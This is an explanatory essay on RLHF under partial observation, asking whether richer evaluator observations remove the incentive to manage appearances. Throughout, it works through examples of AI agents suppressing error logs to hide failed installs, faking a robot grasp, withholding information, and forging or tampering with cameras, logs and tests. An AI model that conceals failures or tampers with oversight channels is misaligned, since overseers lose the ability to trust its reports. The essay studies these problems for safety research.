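# Whether giving evaluators richer observations removes the incentive to manage appearances

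## How a limited view comes to reward looking good

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. Developers use it when people can recognise good behaviour, such as a helpful answer or a clean backflip, but can't write a formula for it. They have used versions of it to train ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude. The evaluator is the person, or sometimes the AI model, whose judgments train the system.

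Evaluators usually judge an AI system after seeing only part of what it did. Someone who rates a chatbot's answer has rarely read the web pages the chatbot consulted, and someone who rates a coding assistant may have only skimmed a log of several thousand lines. A system can therefore earn better ratings either by doing better work or by making the same work look better. The obvious remedy is to show evaluators more, through extra cameras, fuller logs, inspection tools or critiques written by other AI systems. How much this can help depends on how the incentive to look good arises, which researchers have worked out in some detail for a simplified model of training.

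### From comparisons to a trained policy

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the procedure that later work takes as its reference. They trained simulated robots and players of Atari games without giving the learning program the real score. The system acts in its environment by following a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and this produces records of its behaviour. A person watches two short clips from these records, one or two seconds long in the original experiments, and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The training program then adjusts a reward model, a neural network that assigns a number to each moment of behaviour, until its numbers predict the person's choices. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to favour behaviour that the reward model scores highly, and the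 steps repeat.

The system uses a reward model because human evaluators have limited time. Contractors typically took three to five seconds per comparison and spent between 30 minutes and five hours on a task, giving feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. The reward model scores the rest in the evaluator's place, so any mistake the evaluator makes regularly gets built into the reward.

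To get from choices to numbers, the method needs an assumption about how people choose. Let s be a full record of what happened, and let G(s) be its return, the reward added up over the whole record. The chance that the evaluator prefers s to another record s′ is then

P(s preferred to s′) = σ( β × [G(s) − G(s′)] ), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns a difference in return into a probability, and β sets how reliably the evaluator picks the better record. The evaluator chooses at random between two equally good records and almost always picks the better one when the difference is large. Economists and computer scientists call this Boltzmann-rational choice, and Elo ratings predict the results of chess games in much the same way. Because σ is invertible, enough choices reveal every difference in return. These differences determine the return up to an added constant, which doesn't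 affect which policy is best.

The guarantee holds for an evaluator who sees s, but the early experiments already included one who did not. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared on video to be holding it. Lang and Forré (2025) write in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that the evaluators sometimes believed the robot had grasped the object and rewarded it. The researchers fixed this instance by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. Lang and Forré also cite a more recent experiment of the same kind, in which a simulated overseer could not tell whether the goal a system had reached was a diamond (good) or a ghost (bad), and the system learned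 to approach the ghost.

### What training maximises

Lang, Foote and colleagues formalized this kind of failure in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (NeurIPS 2024). They change one assumption in the standard account of RLHF. The policy still has access to the full state of its environment, but the evaluator receives only an observation.

A channel is any source of evidence that the evaluator has about the behaviour, such as a camera, a log, a test result or a critique. The observation, o, is everything that arrives through all the channels. The evaluator belief, B(s | o), is the probability that the evaluator gives to each possible record s after seeing o. The main results hold for any belief, whether it comes from careful reasoning or a bad guess.

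The evaluator in this model still cares about what happened and has no special fondness for good-looking logs. The true return of a record is G(s), its value by the evaluator's own standards. But an evaluator who cannot see s has to fall back on an average over the possibilities:

apparent return of o = the sum, over all records s, of B(s | o) × G(s).

Choices now follow the σ formula with apparent returns in place of true ones. The training program has no information about this substitution and treats each choice as a judgment of the actual records. Given unlimited comparisons, it therefore infers a return function G_obs, which assigns to each record s the apparent return of the observation that s produces. The next stage of training searches for a policy that scores well on G_obs.

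A policy's average true return is J, and its average apparent return is J_obs. The evaluator wants the policy with the highest J, but standard RLHF selects the one with the highest J_obs. Both average the same values and differ only in their weights. J weights each possible outcome by how often the policy produces it, while J_obs weights it by how often the evaluator thinks the policy did. Managing appearances means spending effort, or accepting a worse result, to raise J_obs.

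Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J in one special case, where the evaluator knows exactly which policy produced the behaviour, knows how the environment works and reasons perfectly from there. Such an evaluator could watch nothing and still give the right verdict on average. Lang and colleagues rightly call this case unrealistic, but it suggests that missing information does harm in combination with an evaluator's belief about the policy that stays fixed while training changes the policy.

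### Hiding a failed installation

In the paper's main example, an AI agent has to install Nvidia drivers on a user's computer and then CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. The evaluator sees a log of messages. Once the drivers are installed, the agent can either stop or try to install CUDA. If it tries the normal way, the log records whether the installation succeeded or failed. It can also use a command that discards error messages, so that the log still records any success but shows nothing if the installation fails.

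The evaluator gains 1 if the agent installs the drivers and another 10 if it installs CUDA. The evaluator loses 5 if the CUDA installation fails, or 5 + r if the agent hides the failure, where r is the evaluator's extra dislike of hidden errors. The probability of success is p.

Suppose the log confirms the drivers and contains nothing about CUDA. Either the agent stopped, and the true return is 1, or it tried, failed and suppressed the error, and the true return is −4 − r. Let p_H be the probability the evaluator assigns to the hidden failure. The apparent return of this log is then 1 − p_H × (5 + r).

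Logging and suppressing errors differ only when the installation fails, so the comparison between them comes down to that case. A visible failure takes 5 off the apparent return. A hidden one takes off p_H × (5 + r), the evaluator's suspicion multiplied by the cost of what he or she suspects. Suppression therefore looks better whenever

p_H < 5 / (5 + r).

With r = 1, the value in the paper's main experiments, the switch comes at 5/6, or about 83%, so an evaluator who is 80% sure that a silent log conceals a failure still rewards the agent for concealing it. If the evaluator minds concealment more, less suspicion is enough to deter it. At r = 5, the switch point falls to one half.

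The paper's formulas give the following averages when the installation succeeds half the time (p = 0.5) and r = 1.

| | Install, log errors | Install, suppress errors | Stop after drivers | Training selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True return | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | |
| Apparent return, p_H = 0.1 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 0.4 | Suppress errors |
| Apparent return, p_H = 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | −2.0 | Suppress errors |
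| Apparent return, p_H = 0.9 | 3.5 | 3.3 | −4.4 | Log errors |

The true returns are the same in every row. Only the evaluator's interpretation of a silent log changes, and that is enough to change what the agent learns to do.

Evaluators should be more suspicious at this setting of p, but suspicion is not enough when the chance of success is below one third. The installation is then no longer worth attempting, and the best course is to install the drivers and stop. Standard RLHF never selects that course, at any level of suspicion, as long as success is possible. An attempt with errors suppressed ends either in a visible success or in the same log that stopping would have produced, so it cannot look worse than stopping. Suspicion only changes which wrong action training selects. At p = 0.1 and p_H = 0.9, stopping looks too much like a hidden failure, so training selects the installation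 with normal logging, even though it will probably fail. The true return is −2.5, compared with 1 for stopping.

### Paying to be seen

In the second example, the agent installs the programming language Python and can then install a library called NumPy. The default setting logs only errors, so a successful installation produces no log output. The agent can add a "verbose" option that also logs successes, but this produces a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. Once Python is installed, the paper's formulas imply that NumPy adds 5 to the true value, a failure subtracts 1, and the long log after a success subtracts r. With p = 0.5 and r = 1, the average true value is 2 for a default installation, 1.5 for a verbose one and 0 for stopping, so the agent should install NumPy with the default setting.

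A silent log now has an innocent explanation and a disappointing one. Let p_D be the probability that the evaluator gives to a quiet success. Stopping then has an apparent value of 5 × p_D, and the verbose installation keeps its value of 1.5, since it leaves nothing to guess. Training switches between them at

q = (p × (6 − r) − 1) / 5,

which is 0.3 for these numbers. If the evaluator's trust is below 0.3, training selects the verbose installation, and the agent gives up some true return to prove that it did the job. If trust is above 0.3, the agent installs nothing and collects credit for a NumPy installation that the evaluator assumes took place.

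The quiet installation is the right answer, but unless it is certain to succeed, it never scores best, however much the evaluator trusts the agent. At best it produces the same silent log as doing nothing, and at worst it produces a visible error. The evaluator's level of trust therefore determines only whether the agent shows off or shirks.

Lang and colleagues checked these switch points by simulation. They fitted a reward model to a synthetic evaluator's choice probabilities over every pair of possible runs (28 pairs in the first example), then computed the best policy under that model. They repeated this for a range of penalties and beliefs. In the first example, the behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts. In the second, it did so in all but four settings, where training produced verbose logging although the theory predicted that the agent would stop. This close agreement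 is a good check on the algebra but weak evidence about large language models, since the environments have only a handful of states and the evaluator was built to follow the assumed choice rule.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The examples go wrong in two ways, and Lang and colleagues define both using the evaluator's errors. A record's overestimation error, E⁺, is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return. Its underestimation error, E⁻, is the amount by which its apparent return falls short of its true return. Each error is zero otherwise. A policy's errors are the averages over the records it produces. The definitions then compare one policy with a reference policy, normally the truly best one.

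- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference policy, and a higher apparent return.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy, and a lower true return.

Suppressing the CUDA errors is deceptive inflation, and verbose logging is overjustification. The second term comes from psychology, where it describes people who come to depend on outside rewards to keep working at a task. The paper illustrates it with a doctoral student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could report on last week's work in 15 minutes and leave the rest for planning. Describing the work in detail for the full hour would give the adviser a more accurate picture but leave no time to plan. Because correcting an underestimate is normally good, behavior counts as overjustification only if it also lowers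 the true return.

A single policy can meet both definitions. With a trusting evaluator, the agent that skips installing NumPy raises the overestimation error from 0 to 4.5 (at p_D = 0.9). It also removes the small underestimate that a quiet installation would have produced, and it lowers the true return.

Theorem 4.5, the paper's central result, assumes deterministic observations, meaning that a given state of the environment always produces the same observation, although several states may share one. Suppose one policy maximizes apparent return but not true return, and another maximizes true return but not apparent return. Relative to the second policy, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both.

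The proof is a piece of bookkeeping. On any record the evaluator overestimates, underestimates or gets it right, so the difference between apparent and true return is the overestimate minus the underestimate. Averaged over a policy's records, this becomes

J_obs − J = average E⁺ − average E⁻.

Moving from the truly best policy to the one that training selects raises J_obs, because training selects for it, and lowers J, because the starting policy was the best available. The gap between J_obs and J therefore widens. Since that gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, either overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall. If overestimation rises along with apparent return, the result is deceptive inflation. If underestimation falls along with true return, the result is overjustification. In the middle row of the CUDA table, true return drops from 3.5 to 3.0, apparent return rises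 from 3.5 to 4.5, and the new gap of 1.5 consists entirely of overestimation.

This bookkeeping also works for random observations, but the earlier claim that standard RLHF maximises J_obs depends on observations being deterministic. If the same events can produce different observations, the learner fits an average of several choice probabilities, and applying the inverse of σ to that average does not recover the difference in average apparent return.

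The theorem is conditional and does not establish that a limited view always spoils training. In the CUDA example with p = 0.5 and a suspicious enough evaluator, RLHF selects the right policy. The theorem also does not give the size of the loss. An evaluator's error does not by itself show that a policy is bad. The paper's appendix includes a case where the selected policy is optimal but looks better than it is, and another where it is suboptimal but looks worse than it is.

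The definitions do not refer to intention. The agent that discards error messages need not represent the evaluator, have beliefs about what the evaluator thinks, or plan anything. Among the behaviours tried in training, those that leave no error messages in the logs score better, so the policy shifts towards them. Lang and colleagues defend the word "deceptive" with a definition from earlier work on AI deception, which requires only that a system systematically induce false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. Readers who reserve the word for deliberate lying can use another without changing the mathematics. The incentive also does not depend on a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, a popular variant that trains the policy directly on the comparisons, converges on the same target when the comparisons rest on partial observations.

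The incentive applies even to events that the policy did not cause. In one of the appendix examples, an episode can begin in a bad state or a good one, and the two look alike to the evaluator. After a bad start, the agent can pass through the good state and collect a reward there, but the observations then reveal how the episode began. It can also skip the reward and go straight to the end, which produces the same observations as a good start. If the bad start is bad enough, standard RLHF selects a policy that skips the reward to hide it. With the values reversed, the agent gives up reward to reveal a good start.

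### What the model leaves out

This analysis assumes a single evaluator with fixed values. Real training pools the judgments of many people who disagree, although a company that gives its evaluators a common written standard comes closer to the assumption. The analysis also assumes unlimited comparisons and a learner flexible enough to represent G_obs. Unlike the total from an ordinary reward model, G_obs is not always a sum of rewards for separate moments.

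The evaluator belief is also an idealisation. Nobody assigns a probability to every possible history of a computer system. Lang and Forré instead model evaluators, more plausibly, as judging how strongly a few high-level features are present. They also separate two difficulties that are combined in the earlier model. An evaluator may lack access to what happened, or may have complete access but lack the competence to judge it, as when someone reads every line of an attempted mathematical proof but cannot tell whether it is correct. The installation examples concern only access.

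Observations in the model depend only on the state of the environment, which excludes an important source of evidence, the agent's own account of its work. Lang and colleagues mention an AI system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures the owner that they are growing. A system that writes part of the evidence about itself has more room to manage appearances than the installation agent, so in this respect the problem is probably worse than it is in the model.

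The remaining simplification is Boltzmann-rational choice. The authors concede that people are less consistent than this, but they consider the assumption generous and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. One of their examples suggests that the difficulty would remain under any choice rule. An agent has three actions. The first leads to an outcome that the evaluator can recognise, and the second always leads to a mediocre outcome. The third usually leads to the best outcome, which looks exactly like the mediocre one, but occasionally leads to the first action's outcome instead. Whatever rule the evaluator uses to vote, training never selects the third action, because the mediocre and best outcomes produce the same observation. If the votes favour that observation, training selects the second action, which produces it every time; if they favour the recognisable outcome, training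 selects the first. It could still help for the learner to use a model of the evaluator's beliefs, which the authors also explore, or for the evaluator to see something that distinguishes the two outcomes.

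## The argument for showing evaluators more, and when it holds

In the example with three actions, the difficulty disappears once the evaluator can tell the best outcome from the mediocre one. The action that usually leads to the best outcome then earns the best ratings, and training selects it. Anyone who proposes to show evaluators more is betting that this works in general. The argument has three premises:

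1. An AI system gains from managing appearances only because apparent return and true return differ.
2. Showing the evaluator more brings them closer together.
3. Bringing them closer together removes the gain.

Showing evaluators more is appealing partly because developers can do it with ordinary tools. They can add a camera or keep a fuller log without knowing what evaluators believe or how the AI system works inside.

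A new observation channel might make the evaluator's judgments more accurate on average, reduce the gain from managing appearances, or ensure that no policy gains from it. Only the last would remove the incentive, and it is the guarantee developers want. Average accuracy is easy to measure, but it can improve a good deal without changing what training selects.

### The error advantage

Let e(π) be the average evaluation error of a policy π, meaning J_obs(π) − J(π). It is positive when the policy's work looks better than it is. Apparent return is then true return plus error. If π* is the truly best policy and π is a worse one, π scores at least as well in training when

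J(π) + e(π) ≥ J(π*) + e(π*),

which rearranges to

e(π) − e(π*) ≥ J(π*) − J(π).

A worse policy can win only if its error advantage (the left side) is at least as large as its loss in true return (the right side).

An evaluator's error is therefore harmless in itself. An evaluator who overrates every policy by five points still ranks them correctly. Unequal errors are also harmless as long as the difference between them is smaller than the difference in true return. In the CUDA example, with even odds of success and r = 1, suppressing error messages lowers true return by 0.5. If the evaluator assigns a 10% probability to a hidden failure, suppression has an error advantage of 2.7. At 50%, the advantage falls to 1.5, which is still more than 0.5, so the agent still suppresses. At 90%, it is 0.3, and the agent logs its errors even though the evaluator still overrates suppression. This example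 changes the evaluator's suspicion rather than the evidence, but the same arithmetic would apply to a new observation channel.

A weaker version of the argument holds. If every policy's error is within ε of zero, the errors of any two policies differ by at most 2ε, so the policy that training selects is at most 2ε worse than the best one. But the ε bound must hold for every policy the agent can find. Developers measure errors on behaviour they have already seen, while training searches for behaviour that scores higher, and a more capable agent can search more widely. The average error on known behaviour doesn't bound the error on behaviour the agent has yet to find.

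A new channel may not even narrow the gap, because the gap is the difference between overestimation and underestimation, and the two can cancel. Suppose a policy has unseen failures, which lead the evaluator to overestimate its return by 3 on average, and unseen successes, which lead to an underestimate of 3. Its apparent return is correct. A channel that reveals only the successes removes the underestimate and opens a gap of 3, so the evaluator now overestimates the policy even though the new information is true.

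In the idealised model, weakening the incentive to manage appearances without removing it makes no difference, because training finds the policy with the highest apparent return, however narrow its margin. Real training stops early and explores unevenly, so a smaller margin probably helps in practice, but the idealised model gives no way to estimate how much.

Developers can also leave the evaluator's errors uncorrected and penalise the agent for deception. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, use the condition above from Lang and colleagues to set the penalty. A monitoring model reads the full record of the agent's behaviour and writes a critique, a verifier checks the critique, and the agent loses reward for any deception that the verifier confirms. They prove that with a perfect verifier, honest behaviour is the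 only stable result if some truly best policy is honest and the expected penalty for every dishonest policy exceeds its error advantage. A smaller penalty would be enough for a dishonest policy that does worse work, since its loss in true return already offsets part of the advantage. But to set the penalty, developers need an upper limit on the error advantages, and these are hard to know for the same reason that the evaluator makes the errors.

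### A channel that helps, then backfires

To illustrate how the condition behaves as channels and tricks accumulate, suppose honest work has a true return of 10 but looks like 8 because parts of it are hard to see. A fake is worth 3 but looks like 9. The developer then adds a second channel, and the agent later finds a way to forge both channels, which takes still more effort away from the task.

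| | True return | Apparent return, one channel | Apparent return, two channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Fake that fools the original channel | 3 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Fake that fools both channels | 1 | – | 8.5 |

With one channel, the evaluator overrates the fake by 6 and underrates honest work by 2. This gives the fake an error advantage of 8, which exceeds its loss of 7, so training selects the fake. Adding the second channel cuts the error advantage to 6.5, which is less than the loss, so training selects honest work even though the evaluator still overrates the fake by 4.5.

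Forging both channels brings the problem back, because its error advantage of 9.5 exceeds the loss of 9. Training now selects work worth 1, whereas it selected work worth 3 before the developer added anything. Yet the developer's tests could have looked excellent, because the evaluator's accuracy had improved or stayed the same on both behaviours that existed at the time. Whether agents can forge several channels at once is an empirical question, but the argument for richer observation does not rule it out.

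The developer could have done better with a channel that made honest work look like 9.5. The original fake would then have lost even if it still looked like 9, and so would the double forgery at 8.5. Evidence that exposes one fake may not affect others, but evidence that shows evaluators more of honest work's value raises the score that every fake must beat, including fakes nobody has thought of, because the error on the best policy, e(π*), appears in every comparison.

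However, such evidence has to be easy to provide and read. In the NumPy example, the only proof of success was a long log that the evaluator disliked. If the default setting printed one short line after a success, the ordinary installation would look as good as it is, and training would select it.

### The robot hand

In an early case, a simulated robot only seemed to grasp an object, and giving evaluators more evidence dealt with the trick. The researchers added white lines as a depth cue, which lowered the apparent return of the fake grasp but not that of a real one.

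The conditions were favourable. In this task, the robot had no obvious way to move or redraw the lines. Evaluators could take the lines in at a glance, which mattered when a comparison lasted a few seconds. They had to judge a position in space that the scene already contained, and they lacked only a cue for reading it. The researchers also knew what the trick was before they chose the remedy.

The case is thin evidence. OpenAI described the fix in one sentence, as a solution to "this particular problem", and gave no figures for how often the robot grasped the object before or after it. OpenAI also warned in the same post that people who don't understand a task well may give less helpful feedback, which a depth cue does not correct. The episode shows that an added cue can stop a known trick in a simple scene, but not whether a cleverer robot would have found another.

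### Two ways to close the gap completely

If an evaluator sees everything and can judge it, apparent return equals true return for every record, because each possible record produces a different observation and the evaluator assigns probability 1 to what actually happened. The CUDA agent would come close to this if the log also listed every command it typed. A silent log after a suppressed installation would then look different from a silent log after stopping, and training would select the right action whatever the chance of success, even when that action is to stop after the drivers.

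Showing evaluators more helps only if they are missing information and are competent to judge it. Extra observations would not help an evaluator who already sees everything but isn't competent to judge it.

The gap also closes in the special case that Lang and colleagues describe, where the evaluator knows the policy and reasons perfectly but may observe nothing at all. For each observation, this evaluator assigns probabilities to what may have happened. Their proof shows that averaging these probabilities over the policy's observations, weighted by how often each occurs, gives the true frequency with which the policy produces each record. The average apparent return therefore equals the average true return, although the evaluator may misjudge single runs.

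The CUDA agent that always suppresses errors succeeds half the time. An evaluator who knows this policy interprets a silent log as a certain failure, worth −5, and values a reported success at 11, so the average is 3, the true value. If the agent instead always stops after the drivers, an evaluator who knows that policy interprets the same silent log differently, as a harmless stop worth 1.

So an evaluator who observes less needs to know more about the policy, and one who knows less about the policy needs to observe more. Training keeps changing the policy, but *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows that a person can keep calibrated beliefs (beliefs that match the real frequencies) if they know the rules of the environment, the AI system's initial policy and the rule by which it changes. For a large neural network,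 nobody can work out the consequences of that rule by hand.

They add that a calibrated guess about which policy the agent follows is enough for calibrated beliefs about the world. This condition sounds much easier to meet, but it is less reassuring for training, because such beliefs are right only on average across the policies the evaluator thought possible. An evaluator who underrates some of those policies must overrate others. Training moves towards policies that look good, including the overrated ones, so an evaluator who starts out unbiased can still end up with an agent that looks better than it is.

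### Why extra information seems unable to hurt

Even so, a new channel might seem harmless, since an evaluator who finds it unhelpful can ignore it. Statistics has a precise version of this idea. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, worked with a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. An experiment is any way of gathering evidence, and one experiment is more informative than another if, whatever the decision, a decision maker can use it to attain every level of risk attainable with the other. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains an equivalent test, which is whether someone could generate the less informative signal by adding randomness to the more informative one. For example, anyone can make a blurred photograph from a sharp one, but not the reverse. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, extended the equivalence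 to experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

Adding a camera always makes the evidence at least as informative in this sense, because the evaluator can recover the old view by ignoring the new one. Replacing one channel with another may not, because two cameras that face different directions may each show something the other misses, and then neither ranks above the other. Blackwell's theorem gives no guarantee to a developer who replaces a raw log with a readable summary, even if evaluators prefer the summary.

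The guarantee covers people who update their beliefs correctly and then choose the best option. In the standard model of RLHF, evaluators are only more likely to choose the better option, and Emmons and colleagues show that the guarantee can then fail. In their example, a user must pick one of two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A short summary identifies the better setting, and the full manual also gives its value. A user with the summary compares an expected 4 with 0 and, at β = 1, chooses correctly about 98% of the time, for an average of 3.93. A user with the manual almost always chooses correctly when the better setting is worth 7 but errs about 27% of the time when it is worth 1, so the average drops to 3.86. The loss is tiny, and it depends on the assumption that people choose less carefully when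 less is at stake. Still, the user does worse with more information, despite having correct beliefs in both cases.

Blackwell's theorem has a larger limitation here. It compares two ways of observing the same thing, but an AI system in training responds to how evaluators observe it, so the new channel changes the behavior they observe.

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, considers an employer (the principal) who cannot see how hard a worker (the agent) tries and can only tie pay to results. He derives the exact condition under which a further, imperfect signal improves the contract. As lecture slides from Duke University (2025) explain, the extra signal has no value if the result is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it already contains everything the two together reveal about the worker's action. Otherwise, the contract should use the signal. Suppose the result is a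 shop's takings and the extra signal is how much other shops in the town sold that month. The same takings suggest more effort in a bad month than in a good one, so pay should depend on both the shop's takings and the other shops' sales. A noisy copy of the shop's own accounts would add nothing.

This result supports richer observation more strongly than Blackwell's theorem does, because it accounts for the worker's reaction. *Moral Hazard and Observability* is the source of what economists call the informativeness principle, and *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* cites a standard textbook that counts the principle among the few general results in its field. The original version relies on the first-order approach, a shortcut that checks that the worker cannot gain from slightly more or less effort and assumes that this also rules out gains from large changes,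 such as abandoning the task altogether and faking the result.

The signal cannot hurt because the employer sets the pay rule before work begins, foresees how the worker will respond to it, and can give the signal zero weight. Nobody does this in standard RLHF. Evaluators form an impression from everything they see, and that impression becomes the reward. If they trust a channel too much, developers can't set its weight to zero without changing the training method or removing the channel.

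### Watching actions and watching consequences

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, shows how observation can do harm when the principal has no control over what is rewarded. The agent is an expert who cares only about reputation, so the payoff is the principal's belief in the agent's ability, and the principal can't commit in advance to rewarding anything else. RLHF closely resembles this because an evaluator's belief also determines the reward, but RLHF evaluators judge the quality of the work rather than the talent of whoever did it.

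In Prat's example, the world is in state 1 or state 0 with equal probability, and the expert must choose the action with the matching number. Each expert receives a private hint, 1 or 0, and decides whether to follow it. Half of all experts are able. An able expert's hint is always correct in state 1 but random in state 0, and other experts' hints are random in both states. Experts don't know whether they are able.

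Suppose the principal sees only the consequence, which is whether the action was right. A success improves the expert's reputation and a failure damages it, so the expert tries to be right and follows the hint. The success rate is 5/8, and the principal learns something about the expert's ability.

Now the principal sees the action too, and so can work out the state. If experts still followed their hints, the principal would assign these probabilities to the expert's being able:

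| | State was 1 | State was 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert chose 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Expert chose 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Choosing 1 never looks worse than choosing 0, and sometimes looks much better, because able experts never miss state 1. An expert whose hint is 0 can therefore improve their expected reputation by ignoring it. Following the hint gives a 2/3 chance of being right and an expected reputation of 1/3. Choosing 1 instead halves the chance of being right, to 1/3, but raises the expected reputation to 5/9. All experts end up making the same choice regardless of their hints. The success rate falls to 1/2, and the principal learns nothing about who is able.

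The harm in this example arises because one choice makes the expert look better than the other, whether or not it is right, even though nobody forges evidence and the principal reads every observation correctly. An AI system could face the same incentive if evaluators read its working steps and have firm ideas about what competent work looks like. Suppose a coding agent has found evidence, invisible to the evaluator, that an unusual repair is the right one. An evaluator who reads the agent's log may doubt the unusual step, while a test of the finished program would show only that the repair works. The comparison with AI systems is an analogy, and Prat's theorem doesn't cover it.

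Prat also gives an exact condition under which revealing actions helps the principal. In effect, neither hint can be much stronger evidence of ability than the other. In the example, it is enough for able experts to recognise state 0 at least three quarters of the time. Experts then follow their hints even when observed, so the principal gets the same behaviour with more information. Prat also shows that when the principal sees consequences only some of the time, a higher chance of seeing them lets the principal observe actions more freely, because fear of visible failure deters experts from conforming. For training AI systems, this suggests checking outcomes as well as logging steps, especially where outcomes are slow to appear.

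A promise not to look at the expert's action is also hard for the principal to keep, because once the expert has acted, looking can only help the principal judge the expert's ability. The promise is most useful when looking would be most informative. Developers of AI systems may find such a promise easier to keep, since they decide what the evaluator sees.

The evidence from outside the model is suggestive at best. Prat cites a study in which American pension funds did worse than mutual funds. Pension funds have professional clients who discuss strategy with the managers, while mutual fund investors mostly look at yearly returns. But the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways, and the study lists close monitoring as only one possible explanation.

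Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that evidence about consequences can also lower the principal's welfare when some mistakes are more harmful than others. Observation may push the expert towards the action most likely to be right. If the rarer mistake is the more harmful one, as when a doctor dismisses an unlikely but fatal disease, the principal would prefer an expert who makes more mistakes but less harmful ones.

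### Withholding evidence from someone with the same goals

Prat's expert wants a good reputation and the principal wants good decisions, and these different aims might explain the trouble. Emmons and colleagues remove that difference by studying assistance games, in which a person and an AI assistant receive the same reward, but only the person knows at the outset what it depends on. Each may also see things the other does not. Emmons and colleagues define an action as interfering with observation if the assistant could have taken a different action that had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gave the person a more informative observation in Blackwell's sense.

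An assistant often has good reason to be open. In one example, it installs CUDA on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 if CUDA is installed and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment loses 0.5 on average, so the person should do nothing and get 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the person runs the experiment only after a successful installation and gains 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore reveals its failures, unlike the agent from RLHF that learned to hide them. More generally, Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere with the person's observations.

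This changes when the assistant has private information. In another example, a person asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, of which there are ten. The assistant knows which versions will work with the other software on the machine but has no way to tell the person. It does best to delete the incompatible versions from the list, so that any version the person picks will work. Every optimal solution to this game requires the assistant to hide true information from the person.

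Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant has no need to hide anything if it has a free and unlimited channel for sending messages to the person. They doubt that real channels are good enough to remove this need, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them. A developer who punished every omission would therefore sometimes punish an assistant for being helpful, although in practice it may be hard to tell a helpful omission from a self-serving one.

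Whether deleting the versions leaves the person with less information depends on what the person knows about the assistant. Someone who sees only that entries are missing has lost information, but someone who knows that the assistant deletes whatever is incompatible can infer that the remaining versions are compatible, which they could not have inferred from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and they prove that every assistance game has at least one best pair of policies, one for the person and one for the assistant, in which the assistant's policy does not interfere. If a policy withholds something useful, the assistant can switch to a more informative one, and the person can ignore any extra information and act as before, which is also why extra information is harmless in Blackwell's theorem.

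However, the person may have to behave very oddly. In a third example, a user has to choose between two machines that both have ordinary processors. The user cares a little about the processor's brand and a great deal about whether a machine is built for graphics processors, and the assistant needs to learn the strong preference for later decisions. The user could reveal it through a code, choosing machine 1 to mean "graphics processors" and machine 2 to mean the opposite, whatever their brands. Real users would just choose the brand they like, so the assistant does best by disguising one of the machines as a graphics machine and watching which one the user picks. The theorem still holds for this game, but only because it lets the user adopt the code. Evaluators who rate an AI system's work don't arrange codes with it, and they usually believe what a log shows.

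## New channels as targets for tampering

An evaluator can safely trust a log only while the agent can't change it. Channels that report an agent's behaviour are also part of the environment it acts in, which the case for richer observation overlooks. The access an agent needs to do its job may also let it alter a camera, a log file or the code of a test. Adding a channel therefore shows the evaluator more, but also creates another target for tampering.

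Tampering means changing what a channel reports without changing the underlying fact. Lang and colleagues' model of training allows for tampering because the observation depends on the whole state of the environment, including the cameras. A second channel can strengthen the incentive to tamper. Evaluators grow more confident when two sources agree, so an agent that can forge both may gain more than it could by forging one.

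### A diamond, a camera and a thief

The best-known version of the problem is a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu wrote for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety. An AI system operates the SmartVault, a building with a diamond inside, and the owner watches through cameras. The system can predict what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and it searches for one whose predicted video the owner would approve of. Locking out a thief would produce such a video, but so would hanging a picture of the diamond in front of the camera while the thief takes the real one.

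Both plans lead to the same observation and therefore the same apparent return, so the owner's ratings can't distinguish them. The outcome depends on which plan is easier to find and carry out. One commenter on ARC's announcement of the report argued that the bad plan may win because controlling the observation is easier than controlling the rest of the world. Another expected the imbalance to grow, because tampering stays about as hard while honest success gets harder as developers set more ambitious tasks. Putting a picture in front of the camera, for example, takes the same effort however skilled the thieves are.

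### Forgeries, decoys and readers

An agent that puts a fake picture in front of a camera lens is interfering with the channel itself, as it would be if it edited a log or rewrote a test so that it always passes. Developers can respond with ordinary security, such as locks, restricted permissions and logs that the agent can't edit.

A decoy leaves the channel working correctly. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the 2021 report, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The camera correctly records the fake, so securing the camera doesn't help. A different kind of sensor might help, since glass and diamond differ in weight. ARC also proposes a toy world to study this, with two cameras that report colour and a plate that reports weight. To hide a theft there, someone has to push diamond-coloured objects in front of both cameras and an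 object of the right weight onto the plate.

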